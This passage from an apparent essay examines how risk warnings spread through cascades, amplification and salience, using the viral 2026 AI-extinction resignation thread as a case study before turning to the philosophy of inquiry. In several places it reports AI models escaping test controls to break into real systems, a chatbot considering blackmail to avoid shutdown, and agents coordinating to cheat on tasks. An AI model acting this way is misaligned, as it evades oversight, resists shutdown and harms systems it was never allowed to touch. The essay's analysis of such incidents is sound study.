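Negin also searched news coverage from January 1995 to mid-July 1996 and found roughly 80 pieces that commented on whether Alar had been dangerous. All but a handful treated the scare as unfounded, which one critic he interviewed blamed on a publicity campaign by the food industry. The story of the false alarm may therefore have spread by repetition too, and Kuran and Sunstein's article may have helped to spread it. Elizabeth Whelan, the president of the American Council on Science and Health, replied to Negin that Alar on apples had never endangered anyone. He answered that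 Alar's manufacturer helped fund her organisation. Kuran and Sunstein cite a report by the same council as evidence that Love Canal was harmless.

They do mention the rival view of Alar in a footnote, and they say their argument doesn't depend on any particular example. That is reasonable if they only want to show how a cascade could work. But their examples don't help anyone estimate how often cascades mislead people, because they chose cases they thought had gone wrong.

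Wilson and Fuchs (2009), in *Publicity, Pressure, and Environmental Legislation*, argue that such campaigns do more good than harm, because legislators tend to put off action until the public demands it. They count Superfund and the ban on the pesticide DDT among the successes. But they accept that people underestimate slow, cumulative harms, such as worsening water quality, because these are less memorable. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, criticise Sunstein's approach for overlooking the cultural values at stake in disputes about risk. For example, a resident furious with a chemical company may misjudge her chance of getting cancer, but she may also believe that companies have no right to bury poison near a school.

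### The social amplification of risk

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why risks that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public concern and economic damage. Its framework borrows terms from radio. An event or scientific report sends out signals, which pass through "amplification stations" such as scientists, journalists, campaign groups and friends. Each station selects some of the information, interprets it and passes on a stronger or weaker version. *From Information Exposure to Protective Behaviors* explains that people follow their own values in this process when they act as individuals, but follow an institution's rules when they act on its behalf. A government toxicologist might therefore play down a chemical's risk at work but avoid the chemical at home.

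People then act on what they have heard, and their actions have further effects. *Media, Trust in Government, and Risk Perception of COVID-19* gives examples such as legal liability, higher insurance costs and loss of trust in institutions. These effects can reach people who were never in danger, as they did after the Three Mile Island accident. *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) treats low-level radiation as an especially clear case of strong public concern about a risk that experts rate as small.

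The stations can also weaken a signal. Kuran and Sunstein mention that about 500,000 collisions between American drivers and deer killed 100 people in 1996, yet the media seldom treated deer as a danger. Nobody campaigns against deer, and many people know them mainly through the film *Bambi*.

Almost any outcome fits the framework, because it allows for both strengthening and weakening. A later restatement, *The social amplification of risk framework*, calls it "a conceptual framework and not a theory". Researchers can't test it as a whole, but they can test particular links. One experiment on AI health advice, *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation*, compared coverage that stressed risks with coverage that stressed benefits. People who saw the coverage about risks thought the technology was more dangerous, and the type of coverage accounted for about 20% of the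 variation that the other factors left unexplained. The comparison included no neutral coverage, so the coverage about risks may have alarmed people, the coverage about benefits may have reassured them, or both.

### Messages passed from person to person

Another way to test the framework is to pass a message along a chain of people, as in the game of telephone. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) set up 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read media articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, and discussed it with the second, who discussed it with the third, and so on.

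Most of the facts soon disappeared. In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information and the second passed on 13 of them. Only three reached the end, all distorted, along with two that people had added. Messages from different chains also became less alike. On average, 53% of the information in one chain's first message was missing from another chain's first message, and by the tenth person the figure was 87%.

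The slant of the message survived better than its content. Positive statements about triclosan disappeared faster than negative ones, so the proportion of negative statements rose. Speakers who thought triclosan was risky tended to leave out what was reassuring, though this link was fairly weak (a correlation of 0.25). Listeners then moved towards whatever slant they heard. Moussaïd and colleagues describe this with the equation

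new view = old view + *s* × (slant of message − old view),

where views run from 0 (no risk) to 1 (high risk), the slant is the share of negative statements among the positive and negative ones, and *s* was about 0.45 in their experiment. For example, someone who starts at 0.65 and hears a message that is 90% negative moves to about 0.76. She then passes on a message that fits her new view.

In computer simulations based on the results, a balanced message gradually took on the group's existing opinion, and after 50 retellings it was nearly always strongly positive or strongly negative. In the simulations meant to match the experiment, people started at an average of 0.65, so they already leaned towards worry. A group that began with little concern would tend to drop the warnings, so retelling doesn't always make a risk seem worse. In a neutral group, a balanced message could end up at either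 extreme by chance.

Fifteen chains about one chemical can't show how common this is, and participants couldn't look up the original articles or reply to a crowd. Their emotional state may matter too, since a related experiment, *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, found less amplification under stress. Still, the results suggest what might happen to AI scenarios in conversation. The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* depends on how wages, taxes and votes affect one another, so a listener who forgets one of these links loses much of it. "AI will kill us all" is short enough to survive ten retellings, though a group of sceptics might turn it into a joke.

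### How a risk stays quiet

The pressures that spread an alarm can also prevent one. Kuran and Sunstein imagine that global warming is a serious problem but that people who talk about it get a reputation as fanatics. Those who privately agree then keep quiet, so nobody discovers how many others agree. People also keep quiet to protect themselves against opinions that others might form later, which Kuran and Sunstein call reputational insurance. An official may avoid calling a waste spill harmless in case the public later decides it was a disaster. Similarly, a researcher may avoid a speculative topic in case her colleagues later decide it was silly.

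Warnings can spread poorly even when nobody's reputation is at stake. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* reports an experiment in which networks of people faced a possible disaster and could signal to their neighbours that the situation was safe or dangerous. When the disaster was real, false reassurances spread further than true warnings in the first round. Warnings spread further in later rounds, after participants had gained experience. People won't have that experience with a catastrophe that can happen only once.

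Small differences in how cautious people are can decide whether a group speaks up. Suppose that ten researchers all privately consider some risk serious. The first will say so whatever the others do, the second will speak once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If the second researcher is slightly more cautious and waits for two colleagues instead of one, the first speaks, nobody joins her, and the other nine say nothing. Someone who judged by public statements would think that all ten were worried in the first case and only one in the second, but an anonymous survey would show that all ten were worried in both.

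## Case records of spreading AI warnings

That kind of chain reaction among hesitant researchers may have occurred in September 2026, when an employee of the AI company Anthropic resigned with a public warning and several colleagues said he was right. His post got far more views than similar posts by two researchers who had resigned before him. Comparing the three posts can rule out some simple explanations for the difference, but it can't isolate a single cause.

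### Three resignations

Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril". On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had helped train models at both companies, posted a seven-part thread on X. In the first part he accused them of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". In another he wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

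Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), and the copy of the post in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026) shows the same number. Lichtenberg reports 6.1 million views for Leike's post and about 1 million for Sharma's. These two figures are less secure, because paddo repeats them but draws on Lichtenberg's article, so it is not an independent source.

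View counts can exceed the number of people who saw a post, since one person can see it several times. Most of the views were of the first post, which doesn't mention extinction. It had over 150 million views by 10 September, according to Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (2026). The "kill us all" post had 24.1 million in the copy that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) published that day. Many people probably learned of the extinction warning from television or news sites instead.

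Coxon's post spread much further than Sharma's but got fewer reposts per view. Sharma's post got about 5,000 reposts in its first 48 hours, or one for every 200 views, while Coxon's got 164,000, or one for every 1,000. We would expect a lower rate for a post that spreads widely, because it reaches many people with little interest in the subject. Still, the wording alone probably doesn't explain the difference in reach.

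Small advantages can also have enormous effects on reach. Suppose that a post starts with 600,000 views and that each view leads on average to *R* more, through reposts and recommendations. The total is then

600,000 / (1 − *R*).

The post gets 6 million views if *R* is 0.9, about as many as Leike's, and about 171 million if *R* is 0.9965. An 11% increase in *R* multiplies the views by 28, and almost anything could have caused that increase, including luck.

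### Colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan that was "clearly on track". He replied about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, according to the times encoded in the posts' ID numbers on X. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account. On 13 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

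In paddo's view, the thread spread because of this agreement, since the companies had stayed silent after earlier resignations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it a preference cascade, in which people reveal a belief they had been hiding once they see others do so. This differs from sharing the thread because everyone else has, which gives the public no new information. The public learned something new from Hubinger's reply about what people inside the company think, though not whether they are right.

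Hubinger replied early enough that his support may have helped the thread spread. Amodei spoke five days later, when the thread already had well over 150 million views, so his agreement is better seen as a result of its reach. Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) argues that the volume of coverage added to the sense of crisis, although journalists had little idea how serious the threat was.

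### What had changed since the earlier warnings

The public also had new evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI start-up. *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) adds that Anthropic disclosed three incidents that month in which its own models broke into real systems, and a fourth in the week Coxon resigned. Anthropic first blamed mainly its test setup, but later also blamed the models' recklessness and biased reasoning. Coxon told *Wired* that incidents like the Hugging Face breach had helped persuade him to speak out.

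*One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. Lambert thinks the breach and AI breakthroughs in mathematics had dried the ground, and that fear then spread because it is the simplest story.

Lichtenberg points instead to anger about data centres. Three polling and research organisations found that American opinion turned against the centres in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned. By September, people who disliked the industry for raising their electricity bills may have been more willing to believe it was reckless in other ways.

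In a July 2026 open letter, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

| Warning | After the Hugging Face breach | After opinion turned on data centres | Public support from senior staff | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | No | No | Little | 6.1 million |
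| Sharma, February 2026 | No | As it turned | Little | About 1 million |
| Open letter, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No comparable figure |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 169 million |

The letter came after the breach, when most people already opposed data centres, and it had more senior supporters than Coxon did. Yet Lichtenberg says that no earlier warning, including the letter, led to such an immediate response from politicians of both parties. So those three conditions were not enough by themselves. Coxon's thread also had a deadline, the word "kill" and a protagonist who had quit his job, whereas the letter asked for tools. This is the best evidence in the case that vividness mattered. But the response to Coxon may also have been stronger because outsiders learned in August that the Hugging Face breach was worse than OpenAI had first suggested, or because the letter had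 prepared people to take him seriously.

### What politicians proposed

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister wanted an international treaty on superintelligence. But Republican leaders in Congress showed no urgency, and the House was due to sit for only four more days before the November election. President Trump said he had no concerns. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes Republicans who dismissed the warnings as a money grab by AI companies. One senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, also thought Coxon was wrong.

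Some of the ideas were older than the thread. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders was already drafting a bill to pause advanced AI. The attention gave these ideas an audience, at least for a while.

A kill switch fits the story of a single AI system that turns on people at a particular moment. It would do little about gradual disempowerment, in which companies and governments could switch their systems off but keep them running because they are profitable. A pause might help in both scenarios by giving people more time to adapt and to make AI systems safe. So even if a takeover story gets all the attention, some of the resulting policies might also reduce gradual risks.

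### A slower alarm

Opposition to data centres is a partial counterexample to the idea that only warnings about dramatic dangers spread. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites, 77% of respondents worried about higher electricity rates. Other pollsters found that at least 71% opposed a data centre in their area. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, from opposite parties, both moved to pause or restrict construction that summer.

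Worry about electricity prices quickly changed what companies could build, even though the subject is undramatic. People can locate a data centre and see the price of electricity on their bills, so the harm is concrete and near, which is also part of what makes a risk vivid. A general loss of human influence gives people no specific place to protest. Critics of gradual disempowerment might attract more attention by opposing particular decisions, such as a city's plan to let software decide benefit claims without human review.

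### Paid videos and planned interviews

Some AI warnings spread because campaigners pay for it. ControlAI is a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. The videos on its own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of the popular science channel SciShow, which got 1.8 million views. One of its joint videos was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

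ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, says the public knows far too little about the danger and gets much of its information from online creators. Hank Green made the sponsored SciShow episode but says he leans towards thinking it's silly that AI would kill us. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, which promotes fairness and accountability in AI, objects that money has polarised the debate while civil rights need more attention. She blames both sides. Companies and investors also fund political groups that attack the campaigners as "doomers".

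The YouTuber Drew Spartz described giving one of his videos a more vivid title. The video, about an Anthropic test in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down, attracted few viewers at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. No copy of the video kept the old title for comparison, so it is unclear whether the new title caused the whole increase. People who give talks about going viral also tend to choose their successes as examples. Spartz has since moved towards narrative videos, some of them about how AI could take over the world. If other creators respond to view counts in the same way, audiences will hear more about sudden scenarios, even if nobody set out to favour them.

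Coxon had some help too. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread, and three accounts that focus on AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Lambert thinks Coxon coordinated with journalists and perhaps advocacy groups, as is normal, and that nobody expected the result. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accepts that Coxon's fear was sincere but describes a well-planned operation by a network Coxon had belonged to before he joined either company. The publication Pirate Wires alleged, citing unnamed sources, that a public relations firm booked Coxon's interviews, although he had denied working with outside organisations. SmokingJoe (2026) reposted the allegation in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*.

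Even if all of that is true, promotion is unlikely to explain the whole difference. ControlAI's paid videos got fewer than 2 million views each, about a hundredth of Coxon's total, though YouTube and X count views differently. Good publicity could still have given the thread a fast start, which would matter a lot if small early leads grow into large ones.

### A warning or an advertisement

Another theory is that talk of extinction helps AI companies. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that such warnings can advertise how powerful the technology is, and Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story the industry has imposed. Coxon seems a poor fit for this theory because he gave up his equity in Anthropic, as Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, but a company can benefit from a warning even if the person giving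 it is sincere.

Forlini complains that Coxon was vague. Coxon published no emails or documents and named no project that regulators could stop. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the extinction claim altogether. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he writes that a constant focus on such fantasies has made AI's real harms worse. But he defends Coxon against false personal attacks and thinks the thread was useful because it revealed what people at the companies believe.

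Supporters think the public has finally caught up with events. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, list a summer of incidents in which AI agents escaped onto the internet, coordinated to cheat on tasks and hacked other companies. Security specialists interpret the same events differently. Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits told Hall that they had generally been security incidents, which better security practices might address. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, worried that existing defences were not designed for thousands of agents working together.

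The break-ins should raise a reader's estimate of how likely some steps in a takeover story are, such as escaping a test environment. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI systems would go on to seize power or kill anyone. They also make takeover easier to imagine, so a reader who became more worried in September may have been responding to the evidence, relying on the availability heuristic, or both.

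### Nine experts may not be nine opinions

After Coxon's thread, Zeteo published warnings from nine AI experts. Nine people who reach the same conclusion separately are strong evidence, but experts who share employers, evidence and reading may also share mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between any two experts' errors, the average of *n* estimates is only as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

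independent experts. With nine experts and an invented ρ of 0.5, this comes to 1.8. If ρ is 0.1, it comes to 5.

There are reasons to think the real correlation is well above zero. Lambert says many staff at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, work with "religious energy" in an environment that distorts their forecasts. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a few wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on organisations that take existential risk from AI seriously, creating a supply of recruits for AI companies, universities, think tanks and the government. Two of those donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic.

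Shared funding doesn't prove that people defer to one another, because donors may choose people who already agree with them. The AI safety researchers who had mostly come to see the classic superintelligence story as less likely by 2020 were evidently not just repeating Bostrom. Sceptics also read and cite one another, so their agreement is likewise weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently.

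A community can end up with a skewed list of worries even if its members don't copy one another. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible, bgarfinkel observes that people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. He thinks that someone who first hears of an existential risk might reasonably give it a probability of around 10%, and so should expect a 90% chance that research, if it could settle the question, would show a false alarm. Most of the risks that researchers can analyse will therefore drop off the list, while the others stay near 10%. This could keep both takeover and gradual disempowerment on the list regardless of how well anyone tells the story.

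### Familiarity and concern

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether AI experts who know more about safety research are more worried. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. They rated how well they knew concepts such as instrumental convergence, one of the two theses behind the takeover scenario. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had only heard of it or didn't know it at all.

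Those who knew it better were less likely to think people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. The gap was clearer for scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans. Of those familiar with it, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

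Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. People who learn the arguments may find them convincing. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and were probably more likely to answer the survey. Someone who joins a group of safety researchers may also pick up its vocabulary and fears without examining the arguments closely. All three explanations would produce the same correlation between knowing the research and being worried.

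The sample makes them especially hard to separate. Only about eight respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. They knew the safety concepts best and were far less inclined to call the risks overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics. These few people could account for much of the correlation.

Field also randomly assigned participants one of four readings. One was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and another was an ordinary news article about AI. None of the readings changed opinions by a statistically significant amount, and participants found a sober excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell the most convincing. This is weak evidence against vividness, because only 87 people reached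 this part of the study, or about 22 per reading. In Blondé and Girandola's review, vivid messages had an average effect of 0.31 on attitudes. An effect of that size would be statistically significant less than one time in five in a simple comparison of two groups this small.

One participant wrote that the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk is that it comes from rogue AI rather than from slow structural harms that accumulate. Participants couldn't express that view by answering Field's questions about self-preservation and off switches, so someone who held it might have looked like a sceptic.

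A better test would randomly admit applicants to a course on AI safety. Some of those admitted would read alone, and others would meet weekly with a group. If only those who met in groups became more worried, that would suggest social influence more than learning. If neither they nor the solo readers became more worried than the applicants who were turned away, selection would be the most likely explanation for Field's correlation.

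## Arguments over whether researchers can be faulted for what they overlook

Even if such a study found that AI researchers worry about a takeover mainly because their colleagues do, it wouldn't show whether any of them had done something wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether a researcher can be at fault even in a much simpler case, where nothing is wrong with the researcher's beliefs.

Suppose a forecaster's beliefs all fit her evidence. She gives an AI takeover and gradual disempowerment a 5% probability each, thinks they would be equally bad, and expects an hour of work on either to achieve the same amount. But she finds the takeover story gripping, so she spends 32 hours of a 40-hour week on takeover and 8 on gradual disempowerment.

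Unlike the vivid details in some of the laboratory experiments, the story hasn't changed her probability estimates, so any mistake she has made is in how she spends her time.

### Beliefs and working hours

Many philosophers who study knowledge hold that only beliefs and similar attitudes can be judged against evidence. Thorstad defends a strong version of this view, which he calls "epistemic nihilism for inquiry". ("Epistemic" means concerned with knowledge and belief.) He thinks people have no epistemic duty to open or close an inquiry, gather evidence, avoid trivial questions or investigate weighty ones. On his view, the forecaster could spend all 40 hours on takeover without any epistemic failing.

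She might still be making a serious practical or moral mistake, since millions of lives could depend on the work she isn't doing, but Thorstad argues that it wouldn't be an epistemic one. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of his work sets out two of his arguments. The first is that when people criticise an inquiry, they tend to give practical reasons, such as that looking into a conspiracy theory is a waste of time. The second is that we can explain how inquiry works without epistemic norms for it, so we have no good reason to think such norms exist.

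*Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering*, by Flores and Woodard, disputes the first argument. They point out that we criticise people epistemically for gathering evidence badly. For example, a detective who never interviews the obvious witness seems to be a poor investigator, not just an inefficient one. Flores and Woodard also see no significant difference between responding to the evidence one has and gathering more.

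In *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?* ("zetetic" means having to do with inquiry), Falbo (2023) sides with Thorstad on this point. Someone who wants to cook a gourmet dinner has a reason to go to the grocery store, and ordinary practical reasoning explains this without a special category of gastronomic norms. Falbo thinks the same is true of someone who wants to find something out. She also cites the philosopher Horowitz's objection that people inquire better when they aren't hungry, so if whatever helps an inquiry were epistemically required, eating a sandwich would sometimes be epistemically required.

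The philosopher Kelp replies that inquiry differs from shopping because inquiring always involves trying to find something out, whereas people go to the grocery store for many reasons. He compares inquiry to chess, which has its own aim and norms. Falbo answers that archery, baseball and solitaire also have built-in aims, and that giving each a separate domain of norms would leave us with hundreds or thousands of domains.

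Whether the forecaster's fault is epistemic or practical affects what could excuse her, though it hardly matters to anyone who just wants her to change her timetable. A practical fault disappears if her employer has good reasons to want her to spend 32 hours a week on takeover, but she might still be falling short as an inquirer if the fault is epistemic, even though she is doing what she should do all things considered.

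### Which questions to pursue

Jane Friedman objects that philosophers who ask only what people should believe neglect the earlier stages of inquiry. In *Zetetic Epistemology* (2020), she describes three key moments in an inquiry: a person becomes curious about a question, starts actively investigating it, and settles on an answer. Traditional norms of belief cover little more than the last.

The forecaster is already curious about both scenarios, so her difficulty is in choosing which to investigate. Friedman calls this a "bottleneck", because people are curious about many more questions than they can investigate at once. Friedman thinks the choice should depend on several things, including how curious the person is, how valuable the answer would be, how likely the person is to find it and how hard the work would be. Curiosity is the only one of these that favours takeover for our forecaster.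 It could still be a reason to choose takeover if it made her work better, but we have assumed that her hours are equally productive on both scenarios, so it only makes the work more enjoyable.

Friedman doesn't think overlooking things is a fault in itself. In *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (2020), she imagines standing outside Grand Central Station for an hour to count the windows of the Chrysler Building. She could learn a lot from the crowd around her, but she has to ignore nearly all of it to get the count right. Falbo adapts the case to a window washer called Darius, who notices a child's light-up shoes and a smudge of old gum, forms reasonable beliefs about them and loses count. Falbo calls him a bad inquirer, though he appears to be a good believer.

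Friedman's principle is that anyone who wants to answer a question ought to take the necessary means to do so. Whether the forecaster breaks it depends on her question. If she wants to know how a takeover might happen, her 32 hours are the kind of focus that Darius lacks. But if she wants to know how large the total risk from AI is, 8 hours a week on half of that risk may well be too few. The principle doesn't determine which question she should ask.

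Thorstad thinks that separate norms can govern belief and inquiry without contradicting each other. *Inquiry and the epistemic* describes the traditional view that epistemic norms govern what we believe and zetetic norms govern how we inquire. If so, a forecaster can believe what she should and still investigate the wrong things.

However, what she investigates now will affect what she believes later. This needn't push her estimate of takeover upwards. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a year of research will show a crucial step to be feasible, which would raise her estimate to 17%, and an 80% chance that it will reveal a serious obstacle, which would lower it to 2%. The average of her possible future estimates is

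0.2 × 17% + 0.8 × 2% = 5%,

which is what she believes already. If she reasons perfectly, the extra hours won't bias her. They will just leave her with a well-informed estimate for takeover and a rough one for gradual disempowerment.

Real forecasters don't reason perfectly. A forecaster who pictures AI takeovers for 32 hours a week will, after a year, find them very easy to bring to mind, and her estimate of their likelihood may rise for that reason alone. So even someone who cares only about accurate beliefs has a reason to worry about how the forecaster spends her time.

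### When the wrong thing stands out

Jessie Munton, a philosopher at Cambridge, thinks that a mind can be badly organised even if everything in it is true. In *Prejudice as the misattribution of salience*, she uses the term "salience structure" for how easily different pieces of information come to mind. In her view, someone is prejudiced against a group when their salience structure is unduly organised around it. They need not hold false beliefs, feel hostile or treat anyone differently.

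Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines* gives two examples. Esther is an unexceptional child whose parents know her faults as well as her virtues, but think of her virtues first. That seems harmless, and may even be part of loving her. Mary has many accurate beliefs about Muslims, but the word "Muslim" makes her think of terrorist attacks she saw on the news. Something seems wrong in her case, even though the attacks really happened.

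*Salience Perspectives*, a thesis by Whiteley, considers two newspaper articles that contain the same information but put different parts of it in the headline. Whiteley argues that this difference can matter morally and epistemically because it changes what stands out to readers.

We could describe the forecaster in the same way. She knows as many facts about wages and tax revenue as about stolen weights, but when somebody mentions an AI catastrophe, she thinks of stolen weights. But Muslims have a complaint against Mary that nobody has against the forecaster, since thinking of takeover before tax policy doesn't insult any group of people. So if something is wrong with her salience structure, it must be that it makes her worse at understanding AI risk.

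Munton's recent work suggests how hard it is to say when overlooking something is a fault. In the abstract of her 2026 chapter on ignorance, listed on PhilPeople, she notes that most ignorance seems epistemically neutral while some of it deserves criticism, and argues that the standard theories are poorly placed to explain the difference. For example, presumably nobody would criticise someone who forecasts AI risks for knowing nothing about medieval drainage. Munton also accepts that what is best for knowledge competes with other purposes. According to the publisher's description of her new book, carried by the bookseller Abbey's (2026), the depth of that conflict depends on how society is organised. For instance, a forecaster who has to attract readers to keep her job risks more by thinking about tax revenue than one with a permanent post.

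In a footnote to *Salience principles for democracy*, Susanna Siegel (2021) recalls many discussions over the years with fellow philosopher Sebastian Watzl about whether there is a more general rule that rationality requires people to pay more attention to what is more important. They struggled to say what kind of importance this would be. Fire departments and the microstructure of the world are both important, but someone who rarely thinks about either does not seem irrational.

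Siegel noticed that her most convincing examples all involved journalism, so she turned from rules for rational minds in general to rules for a particular role. She argues that professional journalists are bound by an "importance principle", which requires them to make salient the information that is important for the public to know. A story doesn't satisfy the principle just by being popular. An editor who gave 80% of the paper's AI coverage to AI takeover because it sold well would therefore be breaking a rule of the profession, while a novelist who wrote only about takeover would not be.

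She also distinguishes between experiencing something as demanding attention and experiencing it as deserving attention. The forecaster may feel drawn to the takeover story while knowing that it deserves only half of her time.

Putting an important story on the front page doesn't make people read it. Siegel thinks this is a problem for democracy, which depends on citizens taking in information that many of them have no prior interest in. She suggests selecting and framing the news so that readers see the public as the protagonist, with a stake and a say in the political future. This could suit gradual disempowerment well, because although the scenario has no villain, readers can follow the public as it gradually loses its say.

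### One forecaster among many

Other philosophers judge how a whole community divides its work, so they wouldn't assess the forecaster on her own. Philip Kitcher made the classic argument in a 1990 article on the division of cognitive labour. Suppose that ten scientists can choose between two approaches to a problem. The better approach has a 60% chance of success if five people work on it and 65% if all ten do. The other has a 40% chance if five people work on it. A scientist who only wants to be on the most promising approach will choose the first, and if all ten reason like this, the community has a 65% chance of solving the problem. If they split evenly and the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance is

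1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76.

A research community does better if some of its members are stubborn, or vain enough to want a prize that fewer people are competing for, because they work on what others neglect. Michael Strevens argued that science encourages a good division of labour by giving the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. This may not help much with AI catastrophes, because nobody wins a prize for preventing one.

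The forecaster's skew does no harm if her colleagues make up for it. Suppose she belongs to a group of ten who each work 40 hours a week, and the group ought to spend 200 hours on takeover and 200 on gradual disempowerment. If she spends 32 hours on takeover and 8 on gradual disempowerment, the other nine can spend 168 and 192, which is close to an even split. Her skew may even help, since a specialist often learns things that ten generalists would miss.

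This works only if the others lean a different way or adjust to what she does. If all ten have read the same gripping story and each spends 80% of the week on takeover, the group spends 320 hours on takeover and 80 on gradual disempowerment. Each of them could say truthfully that one person's preference makes little difference. A skew from a famous story is more worrying than one from a personal quirk, because the story is likely to push everyone in the same direction.

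We also can't assume that safety researchers study takeover more than other risks. In the largest count of safety papers, hardly any were mainly about control, scheming or other dramatic dangers. If the count reflects how much work is being done on these dangers, the forecaster's 32 hours might be going to a neglected subject, even though she chose it for a bad reason.

### Thinking about the worst outcomes

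The forecaster would have a better defence if she thought a takeover would be worse than gradual disempowerment. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu argue in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2018) that people with little time to think should consider extreme outcomes more often than their probability alone would suggest.

They treat decision-making as imagining possible outcomes one after another. An obvious method would be to imagine each outcome as often as it is likely to happen and then take the average. This goes badly wrong when a rare outcome matters a great deal. In their example of Russian roulette, a player has a five in six chance of a small thrill, worth 1, and a one in six chance of death, worth minus a billion. Someone who imagines a single round will probably imagine surviving it and decide to play. She would have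 to imagine 51 rounds to be 99.99% sure of making the right decision. If the chance of disaster were one in a million, she would have to imagine almost 700,000 outcomes to have even a 50% chance of considering it.

Their solution, utility-weighted sampling, is to imagine each outcome *o* with a probability proportional to

*p*(*o*) × |*u*(*o*)|,

where *p* is its probability and |*u*| is the size of the gain or loss. Big outcomes now come up too often, so when the person takes the average, she gives each imagined outcome a weight of 1/|*u*(*o*)| to compensate. In Russian roulette, one imagined round is then nearly always enough.

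Here is how the method would divide someone's thinking between three possible futures, using invented numbers.

| Outcome | Probability | Size of loss | Probability × size | Share of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss | 2% | 100 | 2.00 | 29% |
| Gradual loss | 10% | 40 | 4.00 | 58% |
| Mild loss | 88% | 1 | 0.88 | 13% |

If she imagines 100 outcomes, about 29 will be sudden losses, 58 gradual and 13 mild. To correct for this, she multiplies 29 by 1/100, 58 by 1/40 and 13 by 1, which gives 0.29, 1.45 and 13. These are about 2%, 10% and 88% of their total, the probabilities she started with. Her estimate of the average loss is 6.8, close to the true figure of 6.88.

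If she forgets the correction, she will treat the sudden loss as 29% likely and put the average loss at about 52. The method therefore justifies thinking about a disaster much more than its probability alone would, but not believing that it is more likely than it is.

The formula is an approximation that works when the average outcome is close to zero. The exact version uses each loss's distance from the average loss instead of its size, and would split her thinking into about 18%, 32% and 50%. In both versions, the gradual loss gets roughly twice as much thought as the sudden one, because it is five times as likely while the sudden loss is only two and a half times as bad.

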